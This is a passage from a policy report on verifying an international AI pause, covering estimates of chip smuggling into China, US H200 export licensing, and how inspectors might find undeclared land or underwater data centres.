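The share is smaller if China has more chips than this. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts the total at about 2.8 million H100e, and 660,000 would be just under a quarter of that. ChinaTalk's separate estimates from supply and demand nearly agree, but it is confident of the total only to within a factor of ten. The demand estimate takes the minimum that Chinese AI services and training would need, 558,000 H100e, and assumes this is 20% of the whole stock. At 30%, the total would fall to about 1.9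 million, which is what Epoch AI's numbers imply.

Three groups have published estimates of smuggling itself. CNAS modelled 2024 by imagining two routes, one through shell companies that buy small quantities from resellers, and the other through cloud companies that order directly from manufacturers and send some of the chips on. ChinaTalk used the CNAS result as its starting point for 2025. Epoch AI compares the medians:

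| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The groups differ more about the type of chip than about the number. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. Their agreement on the number is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk's estimate builds on the CNAS model and Epoch AI used parts of that model for its resale estimate. An error in CNAS's estimate of the size of a typical dealer could affect all three estimates.

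None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which is generally legal. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), even a modest share of American cloud computing could add more than 60% to China's computing power. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggling adds about 55% to what China bought legally or made itself. The two percentages have different baselines, but renting could plausibly matter as much as smuggling. Renting is the easier problem for a pause, because rented chips stay in data centres whose owners and locations the other parties can know.

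### Penalties, informers and location checks

CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases. That was more than twice the annual enforcement budget, about $55 million, of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. CNAS also calculated that several 2024 cases could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million, so better enforcement might pay for itself.

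Prosecutors have become more active since then. Besides the Supermicro case, Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers worth $390 million, and a plea deal in the United States covers 1,776 H100s that Hao Global is believed to have sent to China. But Epoch AI notes that the Supermicro charges became public long after officials put the company's shipments to the intermediary on hold.

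Rewards for informers could shorten such gaps. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal exports, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). It still needed House approval. CNAS recommends copying the American financial regulator, which gives informers 10% to 30% of the penalty. On a $200 million fine, that would be $20 million to $60 million. Rewards that large might tempt brokers and warehouse staff, who have little loyalty to a smuggling ring. Rewards would be less useful against a state project whose employees could not leave the country.

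Another proposal is to check chips' locations remotely. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia had not gone to China. The test can't locate a chip that doesn't reply, but investigators would know which buyer to visit.

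The semiconductor industry's American trade association called chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster said that representatives of Nvidia, which is a member, told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced at the end of November that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for American government audits.

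The Chip Security Act would make location checks mandatory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to the legislative record in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. By 9 December the act was part of the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days. The text dated 8 December, U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is still a bill, so the requirement is not yet law.

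The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require some means of checking whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden country. The department could choose signals from the chips or settle for periodic audits of the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text does not require surprise visits, so a buyer might have time to prepare. This is a serious weakness, given the decoys that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case. The act also applies only to chips that companies export or transfer after the rule takes effect, so it would not help find those already in China.

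### What would change under a pause

Today's smugglers draw on a huge legal supply. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total equivalent to some 22 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. In a market that large, one cloud company can order tens of thousands of extra chips without looking unusual. A pause that halted production, or sent every new chip to a monitored site, would cut off this source. Smugglers would then have to find chips that were already undeclared or steal them from sites where inspectors count them.

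If China joined a pause and banned undeclared chips, dealers would also lose the Chinese government's tolerance. C4ADS found the university purchases in Chinese government records, so the buyers apparently saw little need to hide them from Beijing. Under a ban, dealers could no longer advertise, and Chinese police could use the same records to find their customers. The market would shrink, but outsiders would find it harder to measure because the resale model relies on journalists being able to count dealers. If the government wanted the chips, it could secretly collect them from the dealers.

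Chinese companies pay up to twice the list price for smuggled Nvidia chips, even though they can rent chips abroad or buy weaker ones legally. Neither alternative would help someone train a forbidden model during a pause, so the price of an undeclared chip would presumably rise well above today's level. Dealers could then afford to offer data centre staff larger bribes.

Chip smuggling matters less in a commercial race, where the leaders can outspend any smuggler, than it would in a pause, when declared chips would be under inspection and hidden ones would not. Some people regard it as a minor issue because it is so small beside world investment in AI. Even the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case is only about as much as Nvidia earned in one recent quarter from legal sales of less advanced chips to China. King also thinks that export controls appear to be working on the whole. But at the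 speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100e, or 15% of Epoch AI's central estimate, could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. The owners of smuggled chips hold them in many small batches, however, and a government that brought them together would create a large site that others might detect.

Two suspected smuggling operations took an average of about two and a half years to come to light. The Supermicro scheme allegedly ran for 29 months before the charges. The federal investigation of Megaspeed became public 31 months after the company took its present name in March 2023, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled in a China chip and spy* (2026). That average is just short enough to give the 32% chance of discovery within 12 months that Gan's example requires. But it covers only cases that were discovered, and if three quarters of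 smuggling stays hidden, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, the true average is much longer. Exposing a dealer is also easier than finding the chips, which may have changed hands several times.

Smuggled parts could add to China's stock of AI chips even without smuggled finished chips. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output of computing power could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. That is too little to win an open race, but under a pause that had stopped Nvidia's production, a secret factory with smuggled memory could be the largest source of new chips in the world. Inspectors would therefore need to track memory as well as chips.

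Uncertainty about past smuggling would make China's first declaration hard to check. Epoch AI's interval spans 1.3 million H100e, so China could leave out 100,000 H100e and its declared total would still fall well within the estimates. If the total seemed low, American officials could not assume that China was lying, because smugglers might have brought in fewer chips than the median estimate.

Owners might declare more of these chips if they lost nothing by doing so. Buying the chips was legal in China, so owners would not be confessing to a crime at home, but the serial numbers could lead American prosecutors to their suppliers. The United States might therefore have to promise not to use the declarations in court. Governments could also buy the chips, as the MIRI draft suggests. Buying 660,000 H100e would cost about $12 billion at the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, or $18 billion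 to $23 billion at one and a half to two times that price. Either government could afford this, but owners who expected prices to rise during the pause would have a reason to wait.

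## US chip sales to China and the bargaining away of controls

While American prosecutors were charging people with smuggling Nvidia chips into China, the US government was licensing sales of similar chips to Chinese companies and taking a share of the proceeds. It had restricted these sales for national security reasons, so its decisions since April 2025 are a good test of how long a government keeps such a restriction when it has financial and diplomatic reasons to relax it.

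### From a ban to a 25% charge

The April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 amounted to a ban, but in July the government said it would grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the change as part of a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD, a smaller American chip designer, agreed to give the US Treasury 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales to China. President Trump had first asked for 20%, as Bauerle Danzman recounts in *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026).

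In December 2025 Trump approved sales to China of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, subject to a 25% charge. The H200 has more memory than an H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed, so each one counts as one H100e. Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the charge took the form of an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government can collect the tariff.

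The Commerce Department wrote the new policy into a rule in January 2026. Officials would now judge each licence application separately, where previously they had presumed they would refuse. The rule also capped a chip's sales to China at half its US sales, which CNAS estimated would allow about 900,000 H200s. By the end of May the department had approved sales of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is smaller, at 660,000 H100 equivalents.

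Few of the approved chips reached the mainland, because Beijing would not let them in. In May 2026, when Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but that none had received any. By August, Beijing had approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). The table combines the House committee's licensing data with figures from unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The first two rows include AMD's chips.

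| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked Washington for permission to sell | more than 3.4 million |
| Washington approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Beijing was reportedly willing to admit, as of July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 |
| Several large Chinese companies had received by November | about 10,000 each |

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Even at $20,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $12 billion. Nvidia may not have counted chips still in storage, or the sources may have exaggerated the stockpile. If the figure is right, the chips could together complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about three weeks, at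 the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China but did not explain why. Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before. Nvidia's new chair said national security was making "major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The Commerce Department had tightened its policy the day before. The new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires sellers to get a licence for chips bound for any data centre that rents out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires one for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

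The rental limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That many chips could reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in just over two weeks. The rule adds up chips across data centres that work together over a network, and a pause would have to do the same.

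### Why Washington sold, and who objected

Nvidia argued that China's AI industry should depend on American chips. Developers who have written software for Nvidia's processors are slow to switch, and a ban gives Huawei a protected market. In April 2026 Huang said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Bauerle Danzman, a critic of the sales, accepts that a ban might speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. But she thinks the administration was auctioning access rather than weighing that possibility, and notes that Nvidia's federal lobbying spending rose nearly sevenfold between 2024 and 2025.

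Security specialists objected to the buyers as well as the chips. The approvals included 272,000 chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that such companies accounted for more than 30% of the approved chips, and doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the risk. Most of these chips probably never arrived, but his doubt about the review still stands, because each licence allowed the sale whether or not Beijing let the chips in. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* adds to that doubt by reporting that the head of export controls had pressed staff to speed up approvals. The department replied that its rule sets significant extra security requirements.

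The Treasury's share of the money is too small to explain the policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that the 25% charge would raise about $6.5 billion, or 0.13% of federal tax revenue. Fear of Chinese retaliation is a more convincing motive. China dominates the refining of rare earths, the metals in the strong magnets that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them, then suspended the controls after Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month. In November it also suspended a ban on selling the United States three other materials used in chips and military equipment: gallium, germanium and antimony.

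Trump approved H200 sales to China a few weeks later. Burnham (2025), in *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength*, interprets the approval as a retreat driven by fear of a trade dispute, with little gained in return. The timing and Lutnick's account of the H20 decision both fit this interpretation. But Huang had also been lobbying for months, and nobody outside the White House can say whether his lobbying or the fear of a trade dispute mattered more.

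China can still threaten to withhold minerals. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A Chinese trade researcher called this a sign of goodwill in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The first suspension lasted a year but the extension lasts only two months, so the US will soon face the threat again.

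### Why Beijing turned the chips away

The Chinese government had also resisted the return of the H20, blocking imports and telling companies to buy Chinese processors, mainly Huawei's. In April 2025 Washington had shown that it could cut off a chip at short notice, and a company that built its data centres around Nvidia would be exposed to another cutoff. Limiting imports also guaranteed customers for Huawei. Some observers suspected that Beijing was holding out for better chips. If so, the tactic worked, because the H200 followed within months.

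Beijing then rationed the H200 based on where Chinese chips still fell short. In July 2026, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training, where Nvidia's advantage is greatest. For running finished models, officials wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors. According to James, most of each company's US-approved allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. The companies could use those chips remotely without displacing Huawei's chips on the mainland.

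This policy was expensive for Chinese companies. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s sold unofficially for more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion in total at list price.

Beijing restricted imports of chips that its richest companies badly wanted, which is some evidence that it could enforce a pause on its own companies, at least at the border. Intermediaries still brought in small numbers, but the tripled price suggests that the restriction mostly worked. Beijing would find a pause harder to accept, though, because it limited imports to build national power, and a pause would come at the expense of that power.

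### What an independent Chinese supply would do to a pause

Huawei's best chip in early 2026 had about 60% of the performance of an H100, and the company did not plan to match the H200 until the end of 2027. CNAS's average of several estimates put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s, less than half of what Washington approved for sale to China in six months. But a secret project would need only part of that output. At that rate, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in about three months, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in another four months.

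Chinese chips would also be harder to count. An H200 sold under the January rule passes through American customs, so officials have a record of how many chips each buyer ordered, although the buyer can then move or resell them. A Huawei chip may leave no record outside China. Legal sales therefore make China's stock of chips easier to check than self-sufficiency would, though for now they also make it larger. For a pause with a high threshold, self-sufficiency could be more dangerous than legal sales.

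An independent supply would also weaken the MIRI draft's offer to let China buy chips more easily in return for a halt to chip research. Beijing has just refused most of a large supply of better chips because it did not want to depend on the seller. A treaty might make that supply more dependable than a licence does, but China would still have to trust the United States to keep its word after Chinese factories had stopped improving.

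Chinese self-sufficiency in chips could make a pause more attractive to the United States, because a China that could build frontier systems without foreign chips would give up more by pausing. Washington has little reason to offer concessions for Chinese restraint while it thinks export controls can impose that restraint without them. But by the time Chinese chipmaking had advanced enough to change that view, inspectors would have many more Chinese chips and factories to check.

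### Would the same government keep limits on itself?

Critics of a pause can cite the chip sales as evidence that the United States would be unlikely to maintain one. Its chip restriction slowed its main rival and meant giving up only some exports, yet it still traded the restriction away. A pause would require a much larger sacrifice because it would hold back America's own AI companies.

The reply is that China gives up nothing in return for export controls, so when Washington relaxes them it gains money and calmer relations and loses only part of its lead. If Washington broke a pause, it would also lose China's restraint. In Gan's illustrative figures, its payoff would fall from 2.5, when both sides keep the pause, to 1.0 in an open race.

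China has used minerals as leverage to help get American export controls lifted. Under a pause, it would want the American limits kept, and it could threaten to withhold the same minerals if Washington broke them. That threat would add to the penalty L for cheating.

A pause would face the same kind of domestic pressure as US chip controls, but much stronger. Nvidia lobbied hard for access to the Chinese market, which recently brought it $2.4 billion in a quarter. A pause would restrict every leading AI developer and most of their suppliers.

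The reply is convincing about an open breach, but less so about gradual weakening. Without repealing its controls on China, Washington replaced refusal with case-by-case review, added conditions and a cap, and then approved hundreds of thousands of chips. A pause would also have rules that could be weakened, such as its thresholds and its list of approved training methods. If companies in both countries wanted looser limits, the two governments could agree to raise a threshold without breaking the treaty. The MIRI draft gives each government a veto over such changes, so either could block them, but it has no protection if both give in.

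Governments can also keep a rule on paper and stop enforcing it. Bauerle Danzman argues that security commitments are difficult to trade away once a formal regulatory process has established them, and that the administration has therefore weakened the agencies that make and enforce them. For example, a ban on Chinese technology in internet-connected cars is still in force, but the office responsible lost its director in January 2026 and can no longer properly enforce it. Formal rules themselves offer limited protection, since the Commerce Department rewrote its rule on H200 chips about a month after the president announced the sales. A pause written into an act of Congress would be harder to undo, but it would still need inspectors, and a reluctant president could decline to appoint them.

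The November 2026 rule is evidence that Washington will not bargain away every restriction. The Commerce Department filed it two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen to meet Xi, when a concession would have been more convenient. But the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), saw the rule as a sign that the Huang affair was influencing policy. Morrison Foerster also mentions possible close scrutiny by Congress. A government that tightens its controls under pressure from a scandal might loosen them once attention moves elsewhere.

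### Do controls buy a deal or prevent one?

Export controls could help bring about a pause if Washington offered to lift them in exchange for limits on AI. So far it has instead let H20 sales resume as part of a deal over magnets and allowed H200 sales in return for a 25% charge. If China can get chips on those terms, it has little reason to admit foreign inspectors in exchange for them.

Beijing would also have to want what Washington was offering. Its refusal of the H200 suggests that it values permission to buy chips less than American officials assumed. But its foreign ministry called the new limits on renting them "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Access to chips abroad may now be the more valuable concession, because China can use them without making its own data centres dependent on Nvidia.

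The value of such concessions will probably fall. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because smugglers get around the controls and better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built highly competitive models without the most advanced chips. The article accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, so they are still worth something in a negotiation. But if the article is right about the trend, the United States should use them to seek a deal soon.

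The opposing view is that controls destroy the trust a deal needs. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry threatens countermeasures and says that the November rule departs from the consensus between the two leaders. If Chinese officials believe the controls are meant to keep their country behind for good, they will suspect that a pause has the same purpose.

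Public protests are weak evidence of what a government believes, and China's actions were milder than its protests. Xi met Trump two days later, although the disputes over chips remained, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thinks Beijing blames divisions within the administration and sees Trump as its best option, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). This view may preserve the leaders' relationship, but it is a poor basis for a treaty, because Chinese negotiators would have to assume that one part of the American government might undo what another had promised.

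Whether leverage or trust matters more depends partly on which game the two countries are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, controls that would return after a violation help sustain an agreement by raising the penalty for cheating. In a stag hunt, every new control makes it harder for each side to believe that the other will hold back. By Katzke and Futerman's figures, China would have reason to hold back if it put the chance of American restraint at about 11% or more, so even considerable distrust need not prevent a deal.

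American policy also affects the allies whose help a pause would need. Nearly 30% of ASML's sales go to Chinese customers, and Bauerle Danzman asks why the Dutch would keep giving up business to enforce controls when Washington sells exemptions from them. The Dutch government could reasonably ask the same about a pause, which might last for decades.

Under a treaty, the United States could lift the controls in stages as inspectors gained access to Chinese factories and data centres, and restore them if that access ended. China would then know how to get the controls removed, and would have something to lose by cheating. But Congress would first have to stop presidents from lifting the controls as part of an unrelated trade deal.

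## Finding a large undeclared data centre

Inspectors with access to a country's data centres could count the chips at every declared site, but they would still have to find any undeclared ones. A pause can reliably stop only projects that need a site too large to hide, so which projects it can stop depends on how large a secret data centre could grow before outsiders noticed it.

### Why the search is the weak point

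Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of declared chips or the tracking of new ones. They compare these measures by their breaking points, the size of data centre below which each stops working. Monitoring and tracking have no clear breaking point because the parties can, as a drastic fallback, cut a site's power or halt chip production. They think a secret factory advanced enough to make frontier AI chips would be too large and complex for a government to hide today. If simpler chips ever became good enough, the factory making them would still be easier to find than the data centre using them.

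Nobody can switch off a site they do not know about, so shutdown is not a fallback if the search for hidden chips fails. Smaller sites leave fewer signs, and a greater number of ordinary buildings resemble them.

Koopmanschap and Barten's ranking covers only what is technically possible. They leave out law, commerce and sovereignty, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A pause might well fail at some other point first for political reasons, and the smuggling of Nvidia chips shows that governments do not yet track new chips well. But if tracking worked, no new chips could reach hidden sites, and the parties would only have to search for chips that already existed when the pause began.

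### What satellites can see

The table shows what outsiders might notice if the owner did not try to hide the site. The power figure in the top row comes from a study of underwater data centres, and the others from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Size (H100e) | Power | Most visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 150 MW | a large construction project, then extensive cooling and electrical equipment |
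| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling plant far too large for the building |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | about 100 kW | none, since the site fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Cooling equipment is the best clue in overhead images. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but must get rid of about 10 MW of heat, usually through cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. But the country has millions of commercial buildings, so 3% still leaves many candidates, and analysts would need further clues such as the size of the towers.

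The claim that satellites can find sites down to 10 MW depends on a single project, Joshua Clymer's computer program for identifying data centres in satellite images. The program identified every data centre above 10 MW in Clymer's sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range, equivalent to roughly 3,000 to 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

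Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one somewhere in a country. If the program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about 1,000 false alarms. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so inspectors would need 50 years to visit them all. Analysts would have to rule out nearly all of them without a visit.

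The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) is more doubtful about searching from scratch. It focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and warns that even these may look too much like other large buildings for an analyst to identify without already knowing where they are. It describes automatic detection as still mostly a concept. Clymer's results are encouraging evidence against that view, but only a search of a whole region, by people who did not already know where the data centres were, would show which assessment is right.

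Satellites are much better at following a site that analysts already suspect than at finding an unknown one. Images of a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, contradicted the developer's announcement about its steel structures. In Memphis, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at a site of the AI company xAI, which had been offered permits for 15. The Federation thinks satellite images could also have revealed the extra turbines. Epoch AI used the cooling equipment at the same site to estimate its power capacity at 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW.

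Analysts get their best view of a data centre during construction, because the foundations can show how many rows of computers a hall will hold before the roof goes on. Companies that sell satellite images keep old ones, so if an informer named a building years after its completion, analysts could still examine its construction. Heat-sensing satellites may help with finished sites. One launched in March 2026 can distinguish details 3.5 metres across, and the Federation of American Scientists expects it to show useful heat patterns from buildings. Nobody has yet published a test of how small a data centre it can find.

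Whether satellites can find a data centre depends on how much power it uses, so the amount of computing that could escape notice grows as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) describes a data centre with about 199,000 H100e and 237 MW of power for its computers. By late 2028, Epoch AI expects it to have 904,000 H100e and 395 MW. At today's ratio, 10 MW would run about 8,400 H100e, but at the 2028 ratio it would run about 23,000. Tracking new chips would stop this growth at hidden sites, because their owners would have only the chips they had at the start of the pause.

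Electricity records are another clue, because data centres draw a steady load day and night. A utility would notice a new 10 MW customer, though smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. A 100 kW data centre would be harder to pick out, because the United States alone has millions of customers of comparable size. A government running a secret project could also refuse to share the records. Vibration or noise sensors could help confirm a suspected site, even an underground one, but they must be nearby, so they are of little use for finding unknown sites.

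### What people can reveal

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement and put more trust in human sources such as whistleblowers. They emphasise satellites less than Koopmanschap and Barten do, mainly because they are concerned with states determined to hide a violation. Staff will know that a building is full of AI chips even if it looks ordinary from above.

The chance that insiders will expose a secret data centre depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose that 1,000 people know about a project and each is equally likely to report it. To give the 32% chance of discovery within 12 months that Gan's example requires, each person would need about a one in 2,600 chance of coming forward each year. The rate was far lower in the Soviet biological weapons programme. If Biopreparat employed 20,000 people on average over its first 15 years, the single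 defection that exposed it amounts to one per 300,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 1,000 staff would have about a 0.3% chance of exposure each year.

AI engineers might be much more likely to talk than employees of Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, many of whom probably did not know its full purpose. The MIRI draft's offer of asylum should also raise the rate at which people come forward. But that rate would have to be more than a hundred times the Soviet rate, and there is no good evidence on whether such offers can achieve that in a closed state. Smaller sites also employ fewer people, so human sources become less useful at the same sizes as satellite images do.

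Published records of data centres are incomplete even when nobody is hiding anything. Epoch AI maps large data centres using news reports, permits, company documents and satellite images. Epoch AI says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that it expects to miss some American sites because no news story or database mentions them. It adds that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

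The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argued in August 2026 that technical checks on declared data centres can work only if each side is confident that the other has no large undeclared ones. It wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign computing power much as they track the material for nuclear weapons, using intercepted communications, informers, satellite images and records of the chip trade. The agencies could begin before any treaty exists and without China's permission. But they might be unable to show other countries their evidence without exposing their sources.

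### Counting the missing chips

The parties could also estimate the maximum size of a hidden stock without finding it, by subtracting the chips they can trace from the world total. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset that estimates who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a particular company. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million that it attributes to China as a whole and 3.36 million with other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of this remainder too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

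Tracing is fairly easy because ownership is concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

For now, the bound rules out very little. A million chips would fill ten sites of 100,000 chips each, and any one of them could run a very large training project. The figure is the difference between two large estimates, which Epoch AI bases on company disclosures and the work of outside analysts. If the production total were 5% too low, another million chips would be unaccounted for. The number of chips smuggled into China is uncertain by about as much.

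Inspectors may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had matched only about 15% of the chips, or 3 million, to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites. At least 12 million chips therefore had a known owner but no location in its records. The subtraction assumes that none of these chips is in a secret site. That is a reasonable assumption if a company is defying its government, but much less so if it is acting on its government's orders.

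A pause would make the bound much tighter, because inspectors could count chips physically instead of estimating who owns them. Manufacturers know how many chips they have sold, and each declared site would have to show its share. If inspectors found 99% of 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would still be missing. That is enough for two sites of 100,000 chips each, so inspectors would have to search for undeclared sites even after a very good count.

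Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites of about 10,000 H100e or more if nobody tried to hide them. They cannot rule out that an actively concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e would go undetected, although they think one at the top of this range would be difficult to hide. The upper figure is a judgement, and they call the range very uncertain because researchers have hardly studied concealment and the abilities of intelligence agencies are secret.

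### Could a large site be under the sea?

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines one kind of site that satellites could not photograph. Companies have put small data centres on the seabed, where cold water cools them. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney in Scotland from 2018 to 2020. Less than 1% of its servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft ended the project in 2024, and the Chinese company Highlander now runs the only commercial underwater data centres.

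An underwater site with 100,000 H100s would need about 150 MW, more than 600 times the power of Microsoft's capsule. It would take at least 75 capsules, even if each were far more powerful than any that outsiders have verified. Teague and colleagues think that existing undersea cables could carry the power and that cooling would be easier than on land.

Repairs would be the main problem for an underwater data centre. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Technicians on land fix many of these faults by hand, for example by reseating or cleaning a connector. An underwater operator would need a great deal of spare equipment or have to keep raising capsules for repair. A rich state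 could pay for this and accept the delays, but the design would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than cost or speed.

Outsiders would have the best chance of noticing an undersea site during construction. Making the capsules takes similar skills to building full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can do, in a small number of known shipyards. About 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that a site this large would need. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot those that stop doing so. Maintenance would bring ships back to the same place for as long as the site operated.

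A finished underwater site would be much harder to find. Its heat would seldom show at the surface, and underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km to hear its transformers. Microphones that close would usually be inside the 22 km of sea that a coastal state controls. Ships and wind farms also hum at the same frequencies. A drone with sonar could identify the capsules, but it would need the state's permission to enter. Teague and colleagues therefore suggest that the parties agree to host sensors and drone surveys, and they expect that a refusal would arouse suspicion.

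They conclude that a state would be more likely to hide a data centre on land, where staff could reach the machines, than underwater. Their estimates are rough, and several figures for existing sites come from the companies that sell them, but the conclusion would hold unless the machines needed far fewer repairs. During a pause, some monitoring of shipyards and cable ships for signs of underwater sites would therefore be worthwhile, but not at the expense of the search on land.

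### How the training limit decides what inspectors must find

The size of site that inspectors must be able to find depends on the training limit. If a hidden site has N chips, each performing s operations a second, then after T seconds it has performed

F = N × s × T.

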